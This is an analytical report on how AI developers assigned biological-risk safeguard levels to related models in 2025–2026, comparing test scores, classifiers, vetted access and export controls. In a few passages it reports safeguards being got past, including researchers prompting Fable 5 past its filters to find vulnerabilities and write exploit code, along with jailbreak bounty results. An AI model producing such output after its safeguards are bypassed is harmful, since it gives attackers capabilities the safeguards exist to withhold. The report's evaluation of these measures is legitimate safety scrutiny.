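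METR (2025) published its own account of the review in October. METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of those as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had never published clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them.

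This matters because the tests gave mixed results. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all but the one on published protocols. The conclusion about gpt-oss therefore rested heavily on that test and on the new one about unpublished procedures. On the test of unwritten know-how, the model passed or failed depending on which group of experts OpenAI chose as the standard. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a few more points would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

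OpenAI did not ask METR to assess the decision to release the weights, or the risk that a better-resourced group would improve the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. METR conducted its review under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of the study.

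Outsiders have checked the method more thoroughly than the result. SecureBio tested models that OpenAI had trained, and METR reviewed documents and data. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned weights, so a fully independent test would require repeating the training, which few groups could do with comparable tools. The later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for the ICLR 2026 conference, has the same main findings. Its abstract describes the "net new harm" as limited, whereas the original said the results had contributed to the decision to release.

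### A harder test than hosted siblings faced

OpenAI published far more evidence for leaving gpt-oss below High than it did for gpt-5-main. The test was also harder than the one Anthropic used for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic did not report training specifically to be better at biology. The difference is justified because Anthropic could have added classifiers to Sonnet 4 within days, or withdrawn it, if its judgment had been wrong. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss has to remain true for as long as people keep copies of the model, even if they use training methods that did not exist in August 2025.

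A harder test does not necessarily lead to a more cautious decision. In biology, gpt-5-thinking roughly matched o3, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. It did not take the same precaution with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which was only somewhat weaker than o3.

The designations differed partly because OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High mainly with later updates in mind, and updates would not reach existing copies of gpt-oss. gpt-oss also can't interpret images, which limits its use in a laboratory. But a High designation would probably have meant keeping the gpt-oss weights private, since OpenAI can't run monitors on other people's computers, whereas for gpt-5-thinking it meant running monitors that OpenAI had already built.

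The published evidence shows that gpt-oss was not a large advance on other open models. It is less convincing on whether the model was below High, because the gap was small, the criteria were secret, and the researchers thought they might have missed some of the model's potential, having used fairly simple tools and limited specialist data. It would have been difficult to use these results to make the affirmative case that Anthropic's policy required.

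Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar rate. They said developers would then probably need new methods to keep releasing them safely, such as ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks.

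## Claude Haiku 4.5: the lower level moves to a smaller model

Anthropic makes a new safeguard decision with every Claude release, whereas OpenAI can't revise its decision about the copies of gpt-oss that people already have. Within five months, Anthropic had moved the line between ASL-2 and ASL-3 down one model tier. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 in May 2025 and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3 in September. On 15 October it released Claude Haiku 4.5, from its line of small, fast models, under ASL-2.

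Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 belong to the same generation, but they launched about two weeks apart with separate system cards, whereas Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shared a launch day and a card. Neither 4.5 model had to wait for the other, so the pair is better evidence on how Anthropic chooses the level than on whether giving sibling models different levels prevents launch delays, for which it is weak evidence.

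### Why Sonnet 4.5 got the stricter level

Anthropic expected Sonnet 4.5 to rival Claude Opus 4.1, its strongest model at the time, and prepared to release it under ASL-3 before it had the test results. In automated tests, Sonnet 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 on many evaluations, and Anthropic decided that it needed the same protection. The designation was precautionary and provisional, as it was for both Opus models.

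As with Opus 4.1, Anthropic's policy did not require a full assessment of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran a broad set of automated tests anyway but left out the uplift trial and the expert red-teaming it had used in May. Leaving them out was sensible, since they would have mattered mainly if Anthropic had hoped to keep the model at ASL-2.

The long virology tasks gave the clearest reason for the stricter level. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 on the first and 0.88 on the second, both above the rule-in threshold of 0.80. Opus 4 had passed it on only one task, and Sonnet 4 on neither.

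The other results were much closer to those of the Opus models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7%, slightly below Opus 4 (41.1%) and Opus 4.1 (42.9%). It matched or exceeded people on three of the four LAB-Bench parts, as Opus 4 had. It did slightly better than the Opus models on the gene-synthesis test, but none of its designs was both viable and able to get past screening. The biological case for ASL-3 therefore depended largely on two tasks and on the lack of any sign that Sonnet 4.5 was clearly weaker than models already at that level.

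Anthropic also concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was well below ASL-4, though the margin had narrowed. On each of the six computational biology tasks, a model passes if its average score stays below a lower threshold. In May every model had been clearly below it on four tasks, but Sonnet 4.5 was clearly below it on three. For two of the other three, Anthropic reported only that the averages were below a higher threshold, which is not the test it had set. It wrote that the model was "trending towards" being able to speed up computational work on pathogens.

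By this time Anthropic had another reason to protect model weights under the ASL-3 security standard, one that did not depend on biology results. It had said earlier that it aimed to meet the standard by the time its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and it now believed they arguably could.

### ASL-3 at the price of Sonnet 4

Sonnet 4.5 was generally available to developers, and Claude users could switch it between quick answers and extended thinking. Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 matches May's frontier model at fraction of cost* gives Sonnet 4.5's API price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. That was a fifth of the price of Opus 4.1 and the same as Sonnet 4, which had no real-time classifiers.

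In May, Anthropic applied ASL-3 only to its most expensive model. Four months later, it applied ASL-3 to a mid-priced model without raising the price. This weakens but doesn't refute the idea that Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because classifiers would have made a Sonnet model uneconomic. Anthropic may have made the classifiers cheaper over the summer or accepted a lower profit, and it has published no figures for either.

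A tier's name is also a poor guide to its safeguard level. "Sonnet" describes a model's position relative to its siblings, and the whole range had become more capable. A virologist who chose Sonnet 4 to avoid the biology filter would have encountered that filter after upgrading to Sonnet 4.5.

Haiku 4.5 gave such a customer another option. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* described it as a drop-in replacement for Sonnet 4, with similar coding performance at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. It cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Anthropic made it available to all users of its apps and through its API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that it was "largely as smart as Sonnet 4", and the argument for releasing it under ASL-2 was roughly the same.

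### How Anthropic cleared Haiku 4.5

Because Haiku 4.5 was in a smaller class of model, Anthropic set out only to confirm that it did not need ASL-3. It used automated tests alone. It ran no uplift trial and no expert red-teaming, gave low priority to tests on which models already scored too high for the result to be informative, and did not arrange the government testing that its frontier models get before release. Anthropic counted five ASL-3 evaluations in biology and published the scores beside those of Sonnet 4:

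| Test | Threshold | Haiku 4.5 (ASL-2) | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | Sonnet 4.5 (ASL-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Rule-out below 0.50; rule-in above 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule-out below 0.50; rule-in above 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.397 |
| LAB-Bench: protocols | Human level on all four parts | 0.69 | 0.74 | Similar to Opus 4.1 |
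| LAB-Bench: DNA sequences | As above | 0.66 | 0.68 | Similar to Opus 4.1 |
| LAB-Bench: cloning | As above | 0.45 | 0.49 | Slightly below Opus 4.1 |
| LAB-Bench: figures | As above | 0.49 | 0.40 | Similar to Opus 4.1 |
| Gene-synthesis test, criterion 3 | A viable design that evades several screening methods | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Gene-synthesis test, criterion 4 | As above | 0.50 | Not given | 0.42 |

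Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 performed much like Sonnet 4 and was "well below ASL-3 thresholds across all domains of concern". The scores support the comparison with Sonnet 4 better than the claim about the thresholds.

On the first virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored 26 points above the rule-out threshold and only four below the rule-in threshold. Anthropic described this score as well below those of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, but it was closer to the 0.85 scored by Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model, than to Sonnet 4's score. Haiku 4.5 also scored about ten points above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic no longer thought could rule anything out.

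Anthropic weighed the first result against the second virology task, on which Haiku 4.5 scored 0.17. Both tasks have one part on designing molecular sequences and another on laboratory protocols. The overall score is close to the product of the two part scores, so a low score on either part lowers it. Haiku 4.5 did well on protocols both times (0.88 and 0.87), but its sequence design score fell from 0.87 on the first task to 0.19 on the second. Anthropic inferred that the model was "not robustly capable" at such design.

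That describes the model fairly but is a weaker argument about risk, because the two tasks concern different biological agents, and failing at one does not make a model less helpful with the other.

Refusals could also explain the low score of 0.17. Anthropic said in the Sonnet 4.5 card that Opus 4.1 had done worse on the second task because no helpful-only version was tested there. For Haiku 4.5, it tested several snapshots, some of them helpful-only, and reported the one that scored highest on most evaluations, without stating whether that one was helpful-only. In May, by contrast, it had taken the best score from any snapshot on each test. If refusals did lower the score, the main evidence against the 0.76 would be unreliable. Nothing in the card shows that this happened, though Anthropic could easily have ruled it out.

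Anthropic also wrote that Haiku 4.5 was "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on three of the five evaluations, apparently counting LAB-Bench as one of them. Haiku 4.5 scored two to five points lower on three parts of LAB-Bench and nine points higher on the fourth, and the averages across all four parts are almost identical (0.573 and 0.578). Still, Haiku 4.5 cannot have reached the threshold, because Sonnet 4 had only been approaching the human level on the three parts where Haiku 4.5 scored lower.

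Small differences deserve little weight here because Sonnet 4's scores on the virology tasks had changed since May, from 0.55 to 0.60 on the first and from 0.635 to 0.58 on the second. Anthropic did not explain why.

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 both had perfect scores on three of the gene-synthesis test's five criteria, and Haiku 4.5 did better on another. Haiku 4.5 scored above Sonnet 4.5 on the criterion that models found hardest, although it passed only about half the time. Anthropic had run its ASL-4 tests as an extra precaution and reported, without giving figures, that Haiku 4.5 was clearly below Sonnet 4 on every one.

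Haiku 4.5 was also roughly equal to Sonnet 4 in general ability. On the software engineering test for autonomy, Haiku 4.5 solved 36.6% of the problems and Sonnet 4 solved 36.7%, both below the 50% threshold. On a set of 32 cybersecurity challenges, Haiku 4.5 solved 15 and Sonnet 4 solved 22.

### A precedent used as a threshold

The decision on Haiku 4.5 was therefore only as sound as the decision on Sonnet 4. The acquisition-planning trial and the expert red-teaming had best supported the Sonnet 4 decision, but Anthropic used neither for Haiku 4.5. It used the kinds of test that had been least able to clear Sonnet 4, and relied on Sonnet 4's results for the rest of the case by showing that the two models were alike.

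Borrowing is reasonable if the models are alike in the ways that matter to a novice. Human trials are slow and expensive, and a developer that had to run one for every small model would probably release fewer of them or update them less often. But Anthropic's own rule is that a score between the two virology thresholds calls for additional evaluation, and Anthropic discussed the 0.76 score further without running another test. A short red-teaming exercise, limited to the areas where Haiku 4.5 had improved on Sonnet 4, would have cost far less than a full trial and addressed the most obvious doubt.

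Anthropic was more willing to omit human tests than the stakes suggest. It omitted the same tests for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, although a mistake would have meant unnecessary filters on Sonnet 4.5 and, with Haiku 4.5, a cheap model open to everyone with no real-time biology classifiers.

Without those classifiers, more depends on the model's trained refusals. Haiku 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.38% of clearly harmful single requests, about the same as Sonnet 4.5. The figure for Haiku 3.5, its predecessor, was 99.72%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two Haiku models differed mostly on scientific subjects such as biological and radiological weapons. Haiku 4.5 sometimes treated a request as academic and gave a general answer where Haiku 3.5 would have refused. Anthropic judged that these answers were not nearly detailed enough to be harmful, and said it was working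 on the problem for future launches.

The same training also cut refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, from 4.26% for Haiku 3.5 to 0.02% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 also did better in long conversations, which matter more in Anthropic's account of how someone would seek help with a weapon. When a user began with a legitimate purpose and drifted away from it, Haiku 4.5 tended to detect the change, while Haiku 3.5 more often continued to respond as if the original purpose still held. Haiku 4.5 failed at most 5% of these longer tests in any category, compared with up to 25% for Haiku 3.5.

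The published results make it likely that Haiku 4.5 was no more dangerous in biology than Sonnet 4, except possibly in sequence design for one agent. They don't establish that Haiku 4.5 was far below the ASL-3 threshold.

### The small and middle models in 2026

Haiku 4.5 remained Anthropic's newest small model for almost a year. Meanwhile, every new Sonnet had real-time biology classifiers. The names of the levels changed in 2026, when Anthropic began to write of models with CB-1 capabilities, meaning that they could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The summaries that Anthropic (2026) publishes in its Transparency Hub show how it placed each model:

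| Model | Release | Biological safeguards | Comparison that Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 | Better than Opus 4.1 on many tests |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | Similar to Sonnet 4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | At or below Opus 4.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Real-time classifiers for CB-1 | In the same position as Sonnet 4.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Same as Opus 5, for CB-1 | Close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests |
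| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Same as Opus 5, for CB-1 | Level with Sonnet 5 or above it on four automated tests |

In each case Anthropic chose the new model's level by comparing it with a model that already had one, so the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Sonnet 4.6 performed no better than an Opus model at ASL-3, so it got ASL-3, while Haiku 4.5 performed no better overall than a Sonnet model at ASL-2, so it got ASL-2. This method is quick and keeps similar models at the same level, but it repeats any error in the original decision. Anthropic never settled whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and it chose Sonnet 4.5's level partly by comparing it with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

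The company acknowledged some of this uncertainty for Sonnet 5 and said it was treating the model conservatively, as it did Sonnet 4.6. It believed Sonnet 5 could significantly help a novice with known weapons but would give people without the expertise only limited help with novel ones.

Sonnet 5.5 came out on 28 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives its price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as Sonnet 5 and a third less than Sonnet 4. Sonnet 5.5 uses the biology filters that Anthropic built for Opus 5, a larger model released in July.

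Haiku 5.5 followed on 7 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*, it cost 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens for prompts shorter than 100,000 tokens, and five times as much for longer ones. The lower price is a tenth of Haiku 4.5's and one 150th of that of Opus 4, the first Claude model to have the classifiers. Anthropic can evidently now run real-time biology filters on a very cheap, high-volume product, as its later figures for classifier costs suggest.

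Anthropic again used only automated tests for the small model, on the grounds that Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier. The lack of other tests matters less than it did for Haiku 4.5, because Haiku 5.5 was given the filters that Haiku 4.5 lacked. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports that its biology safeguards match those on Sonnet 5.5, while its cybersecurity safeguards permit more defensive work.

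Opus 5.5, the largest of the three Claude 5.5 models, has broader biology safeguards that also restrict research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic did not extend these to Sonnet 5.5, although the two models scored 169.12 and 167.93 on its general capability index. Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was well below Opus 5.5 in the skills needed to develop new weapons, and noted that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with long, open-ended research. All three models have real-time biology filters, but they still differ in how much legitimate biology their safeguards also cover.

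## Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: one model released with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In the joint system card, Anthropic describes them as two "configurations" with the same weights. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. In 2025 developers had applied different safeguards to models of different ability, but here the safeguards on a single model depended on who was using it.

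### Who could use which version

Anthropic had already restricted a model to approved users in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. These members could move to Mythos 5 on the day it launched, but in its launch announcement Anthropic mentioned lifting only the cybersecurity safeguards for them. It planned to give a separate group of biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place.

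| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 for cyber defenders | Mythos 5 for biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Everyone | Project Glasswing partners | A small number of approved researchers |
| Available from | 9 June | 9 June | Planned for the following weeks |
| New biology and chemistry safeguards | On | No sign that Anthropic lifted them | Lifted |
| New cybersecurity safeguards | On | Lifted | On |

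On the announcement's account, no customer had unrestricted use of the model's biological abilities on launch day.

Anthropic called the Mythos 5 users "trusted" but did not specify in the announcement what checks they had to pass. It added Glasswing partners periodically and consulted the US government about wider access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later version, records that Glasswing was extended to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. The biology programme started more slowly. In August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in the programme, which it was setting up with the US government, and that other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models.

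Anthropic had exempted vetted Opus 4 customers from classifiers in 2025, and OpenAI had planned something similar for GPT-5. This time, Anthropic gave the version with fewer restrictions its own name. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so customers could not pay to avoid the safeguards. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both versions for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, to help find attacks spread across many requests.

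### What happened to a biology question

Fable 5 kept the real-time classifiers for biological weapons that Anthropic had used since Opus 4. These covered a narrow range of requests, and Anthropic was no longer certain that they were enough. It now worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, in addition to novices, and its models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore added a much broader classifier that caught most requests about biology or chemistry.

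In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered these requests instead, and users saw a notice naming the model that had replied. In the API, Anthropic blocked the requests by default and returned a reason for the refusal, but developers could choose to have Opus answer automatically.

Anthropic estimated that its new classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes people who never ask about biology. Biologists who used Fable 5 were mostly rerouted to Opus 4.8. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. Anthropic had promoted the model's scientific skill in the same announcement.

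Anthropic had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable 5 sooner, and it narrowed them two months later. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), a retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little.

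Fable 5's sensitive questions are rerouted to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so its safety depends partly on the difference between the two models. Anthropic's 2025 policy had allowed this as a stopgap when stricter protections were not ready. The GPT-5 router did the reverse, sending harder questions to the stronger model and its monitors. Opus 4.8 also had the narrow weapons classifiers, but for other biology questions, rerouting reduces risk only if Opus 4.8 is much less helpful than Fable 5.

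The published evidence for that is mixed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, both more than twice the expert average. In the launch announcement, Anthropic emphasised another test, in which models predicted whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would form a working shell. It reported that models in the Mythos class beat a specialised protein model by reasoning alone. But according to the system card, every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had beaten that protein model. Mythos 5 differed most clearly when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data, which made Opus 4.8 do worse but hardly affected Mythos 5. The test suggests that Opus 4.8 had the basic skill but Mythos 5 had better scientific judgment.

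### The two thresholds in the revised policy

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, introduced in February 2026, had by then replaced the one that governed the Claude 4 launch. Anthropic assessed the new model under version 3.3, which has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Known ones | Novel ones |
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical backgrounds | A well-resourced team |
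| What the model must do | Significantly help them make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | Take the place of the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier |

CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold, without the nuclear and radiological parts. CB-2 differs more from its predecessor, CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. CB-2 concerns whether a team could design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

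Anthropic now also publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, and uses each system card to explain what a new model changes. If Anthropic already has the protections that a threshold calls for, it may spend less effort determining whether a model has crossed that threshold.

Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the new model had reached the CB-1 threshold, but treated it as though it had, and said it would have needed compelling evidence to do otherwise. The test scores alone would not have settled the question. On the first long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the old rule-in threshold of 0.80 and almost the same as Haiku 4.5, an ASL-2 model. Anthropic explained that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earned marks. On the second task, it scored 0.91, far above Haiku 4.5.

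Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same classification because they are the same model. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but still added a broad biology classifier to Fable 5 as an extra measure against help with novel weapons.

### Why Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2

Anthropic placed the model near the border of CB-2 and called the decision much less clear than for earlier models. It wrote that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and improve their chances of success.

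The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had Mythos 5 and 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the other three pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40–95 working days to produce without AI.

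Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is a reasonable reading, but there were only six pairs. Even if the two groups had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Nobody did the exercise without Claude, so the results can't show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been.

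In another test, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Experts who tested the model called it the strongest they had evaluated and praised its command of the scientific literature. They also found invented citations, overly optimistic plans and errors that would have ruined the work if nobody had caught them.

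Anthropic gave most weight to the model's poor strategic judgment and to how rarely it produced ideas reviewers considered new. The model sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic also said that AI systems usually do worse in real work than on tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes expertise and repeated attempts. Anthropic had no laboratory evidence on whether the model's biological designs would work.

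The need for expertise is only slightly reassuring about this threat, because a well-resourced team can hire people who know how to use the model. Anthropic also expected better prompting and software to reduce some of the faults, including the invented citations. The model's lack of original ideas is more reassuring, because CB-2 concerns novel weapons and requires a model to replace scarce experts across the whole task.

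The decision is defensible on the wording of CB-2, but that wording leaves out a serious danger. A state programme that already employs good scientists would benefit from a model that made them faster and more likely to succeed, even if the model could not replace them. Under the old CBRN-4 wording, Anthropic would have found it harder to conclude that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold.

### Why both versions disappeared in June

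On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both versions. The directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

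The cause was a cybersecurity report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

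The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not mention biology in that statement, and Anthropic did not name it as a cause. The controls therefore appear to have been unrelated to the biological safeguards, although most public information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic.

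The episode revealed two weaknesses in separating users instead of models. First, the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 as well because the order covered both. Second, a developer can treat groups of users differently only if it can tell them apart, and Anthropic could identify its approved partners but not the nationality of everyone who used Fable 5. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.

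### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which again had identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the new model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Scientists could now apply for access to Mythos 5.1 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The safeguards for approved users were described as more permissive in their field, which was more cautious than the June description of safeguards as "removed".

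Anthropic also offers all customers on its Enterprise plan indirect access to Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan software for vulnerabilities and suggest fixes. Anthropic had no comparable product for biology at that launch.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also one model. Anthropic reported scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a set of scientific research tasks, and attributed the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a similar effect in newer models that score below older ones because they refuse biology tasks, and warns that ability is still rising overall. Anthropic gave a protein design score only for Mythos 5.2.

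### What each design depends on

When Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 under different safeguards, it had to show that Sonnet 4 lacked a dangerous ability. It acknowledged that Fable 5 had the ability, so it had to show instead that its safeguards would keep the wrong people from using it.

| | Split by model: Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Split by access: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true | The weaker model can't give dangerous help | The classifiers, vetting and security all hold |
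| How it can fail | The tests underestimate the weaker model | Someone gets past the classifiers, misuses approved access or steals the weights |
| What an attacker then has | The weaker model's abilities | The strongest model's abilities |
| How the developer can respond | Add safeguards to the weaker model | Retrain the classifiers or remove users, but not recover stolen weights |

Giving different users different safeguards makes disputes over test scores less important. Anthropic blocked most biology on Fable 5 without first needing to decide whether the non-specialists' success in the plant exercise was luck. It could also adjust the boundary after launch, as it did in August. But it has to keep the safeguards working for as long as it offers the model, whereas a correct finding that Sonnet 4 was too weak to be dangerous would have required much less ongoing work.

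Most of the published evidence that Fable 5's classifiers resist jailbreaks is about cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of attempts in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The launch announcement has no equivalent figures for biology. The biology classifier's breadth gave some protection, because an attacker had to hide that a question was about biology, not just that it was about weapons. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August, giving up some of this protection in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

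Vetting has different weak points. An approved laboratory may employ someone with bad intentions or lose control of its account, and its ordinary work may closely resemble the work Anthropic wants to prevent. Traffic records help Anthropic detect misuse only after it happens. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company said in September 2026 it had found cases in which its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons, a claim that met some scepticism.

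Theft is the most serious risk, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers or the vetting. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 security for the new model, which had never covered state programmes that target the company specifically. States are also among the actors most able to use help with novel weapons, and Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, but it did not believe such states were making this a priority.

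## Whether the splits kept products broad and launches on schedule

By 2026 Anthropic could give vetted users a less restricted version of its best model. In 2025 a developer worried about one model in a family had simpler alternatives to a split release. It could release every model under the stricter level, or release the weaker models and hold back the strongest. The benefit of a split release is only what customers would have lost under those alternatives.

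No developer has published such a comparison. The one below is analysis, based on what each company had ready at the time:

| Launch | Stricter level for every sibling | Strongest model held back | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | Probably the same day, with filters on free users' traffic too | Sonnet 4 for everyone, but no new Opus | Both on one day, with filters on Opus 4 only |
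| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Probably the same day, with monitors on the fast models too | No successor to o3 in ChatGPT or the API | All on one day, with monitors on gpt-5-thinking and its mini version |
| Claude 4.5 (September and October 2025) | Haiku 4.5 with the filters Sonnet 4.5 already had | Only Haiku 4.5, about as capable as Sonnet 4 | Filters on Sonnet 4.5 but not on Haiku 4.5 |

The table leaves out gpt-oss because OpenAI could not attach monitors to downloaded copies. For that model, OpenAI's main decision was whether to publish the weights.

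### Launch dates

The siblings came out together in both May and August 2025, so neither split kept a launch on schedule by letting the weaker sibling go ahead while the stricter safeguards were late. Neither company claimed in its launch documents that treating the siblings differently had prevented a delay.

Preparation explains the timing better, since Anthropic had been planning for ASL-3 for at least seven months and OpenAI already had the monitors it had built for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also kept outside testing of its biological safeguards short. Its contractors spent ten days looking for ways around them in the API, and the research group FAR.AI spent one week.

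The split could still have helped if protecting the whole family would have taken longer. Anthropic had already run its classifiers on a Sonnet model, so the likely obstacle was computing capacity. With a fixed number of chips, the 23.7% overhead Anthropic measured for an early version of the classifiers would have cut the number of requests it could serve by about 19%. The same classifier also adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. If Sonnet 4 cost a fifth as much to run as Opus 4, as its price suggests, a classifier that added 5% to the cost of Opus would have added 25% to the cost of Sonnet.

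These figures are illustrative, because Anthropic has not published what either model cost to run. A company short of capacity can still launch on schedule by tightening its usage limits, so filters on Sonnet 4 would more likely have made the free plan less generous than delayed the launch.

Because Anthropic treated the models separately, it could have held back Opus 4 and still released Sonnet 4 on 22 May if the ASL-3 measures had failed a late test. That option had some value even though Anthropic never needed it. It was less valuable to OpenAI, because without gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's router would have had little to route to, and API customers would have had only the mini and nano models.

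In 2025, OpenAI publicly postponed one release, gpt-oss, for safety tests, and it did not release the smaller model first. It probably couldn't have done so with much confidence, because its case that gpt-oss-20b was safe depended on the larger model's results. A developer needs separate evidence that a weaker model is safe before releasing it ahead of its sibling.

### Who got which model

The stricter safeguards, rather than the split, let customers have the strongest models. Anthropic's policy allowed Opus 4 to launch because its protections were ready, regardless of Sonnet 4's safeguard level. Stricter safeguards likewise allowed OpenAI to offer gpt-5-thinking in ChatGPT and to outside developers from the first day.

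The split made more difference to the weaker models. It gave biologists a current Claude model without the filters, and it saved Anthropic the computing costs of checking a large volume of traffic that had nothing to do with biology. Free users would probably have had Sonnet 4 even with filters, and most would rarely have noticed them.

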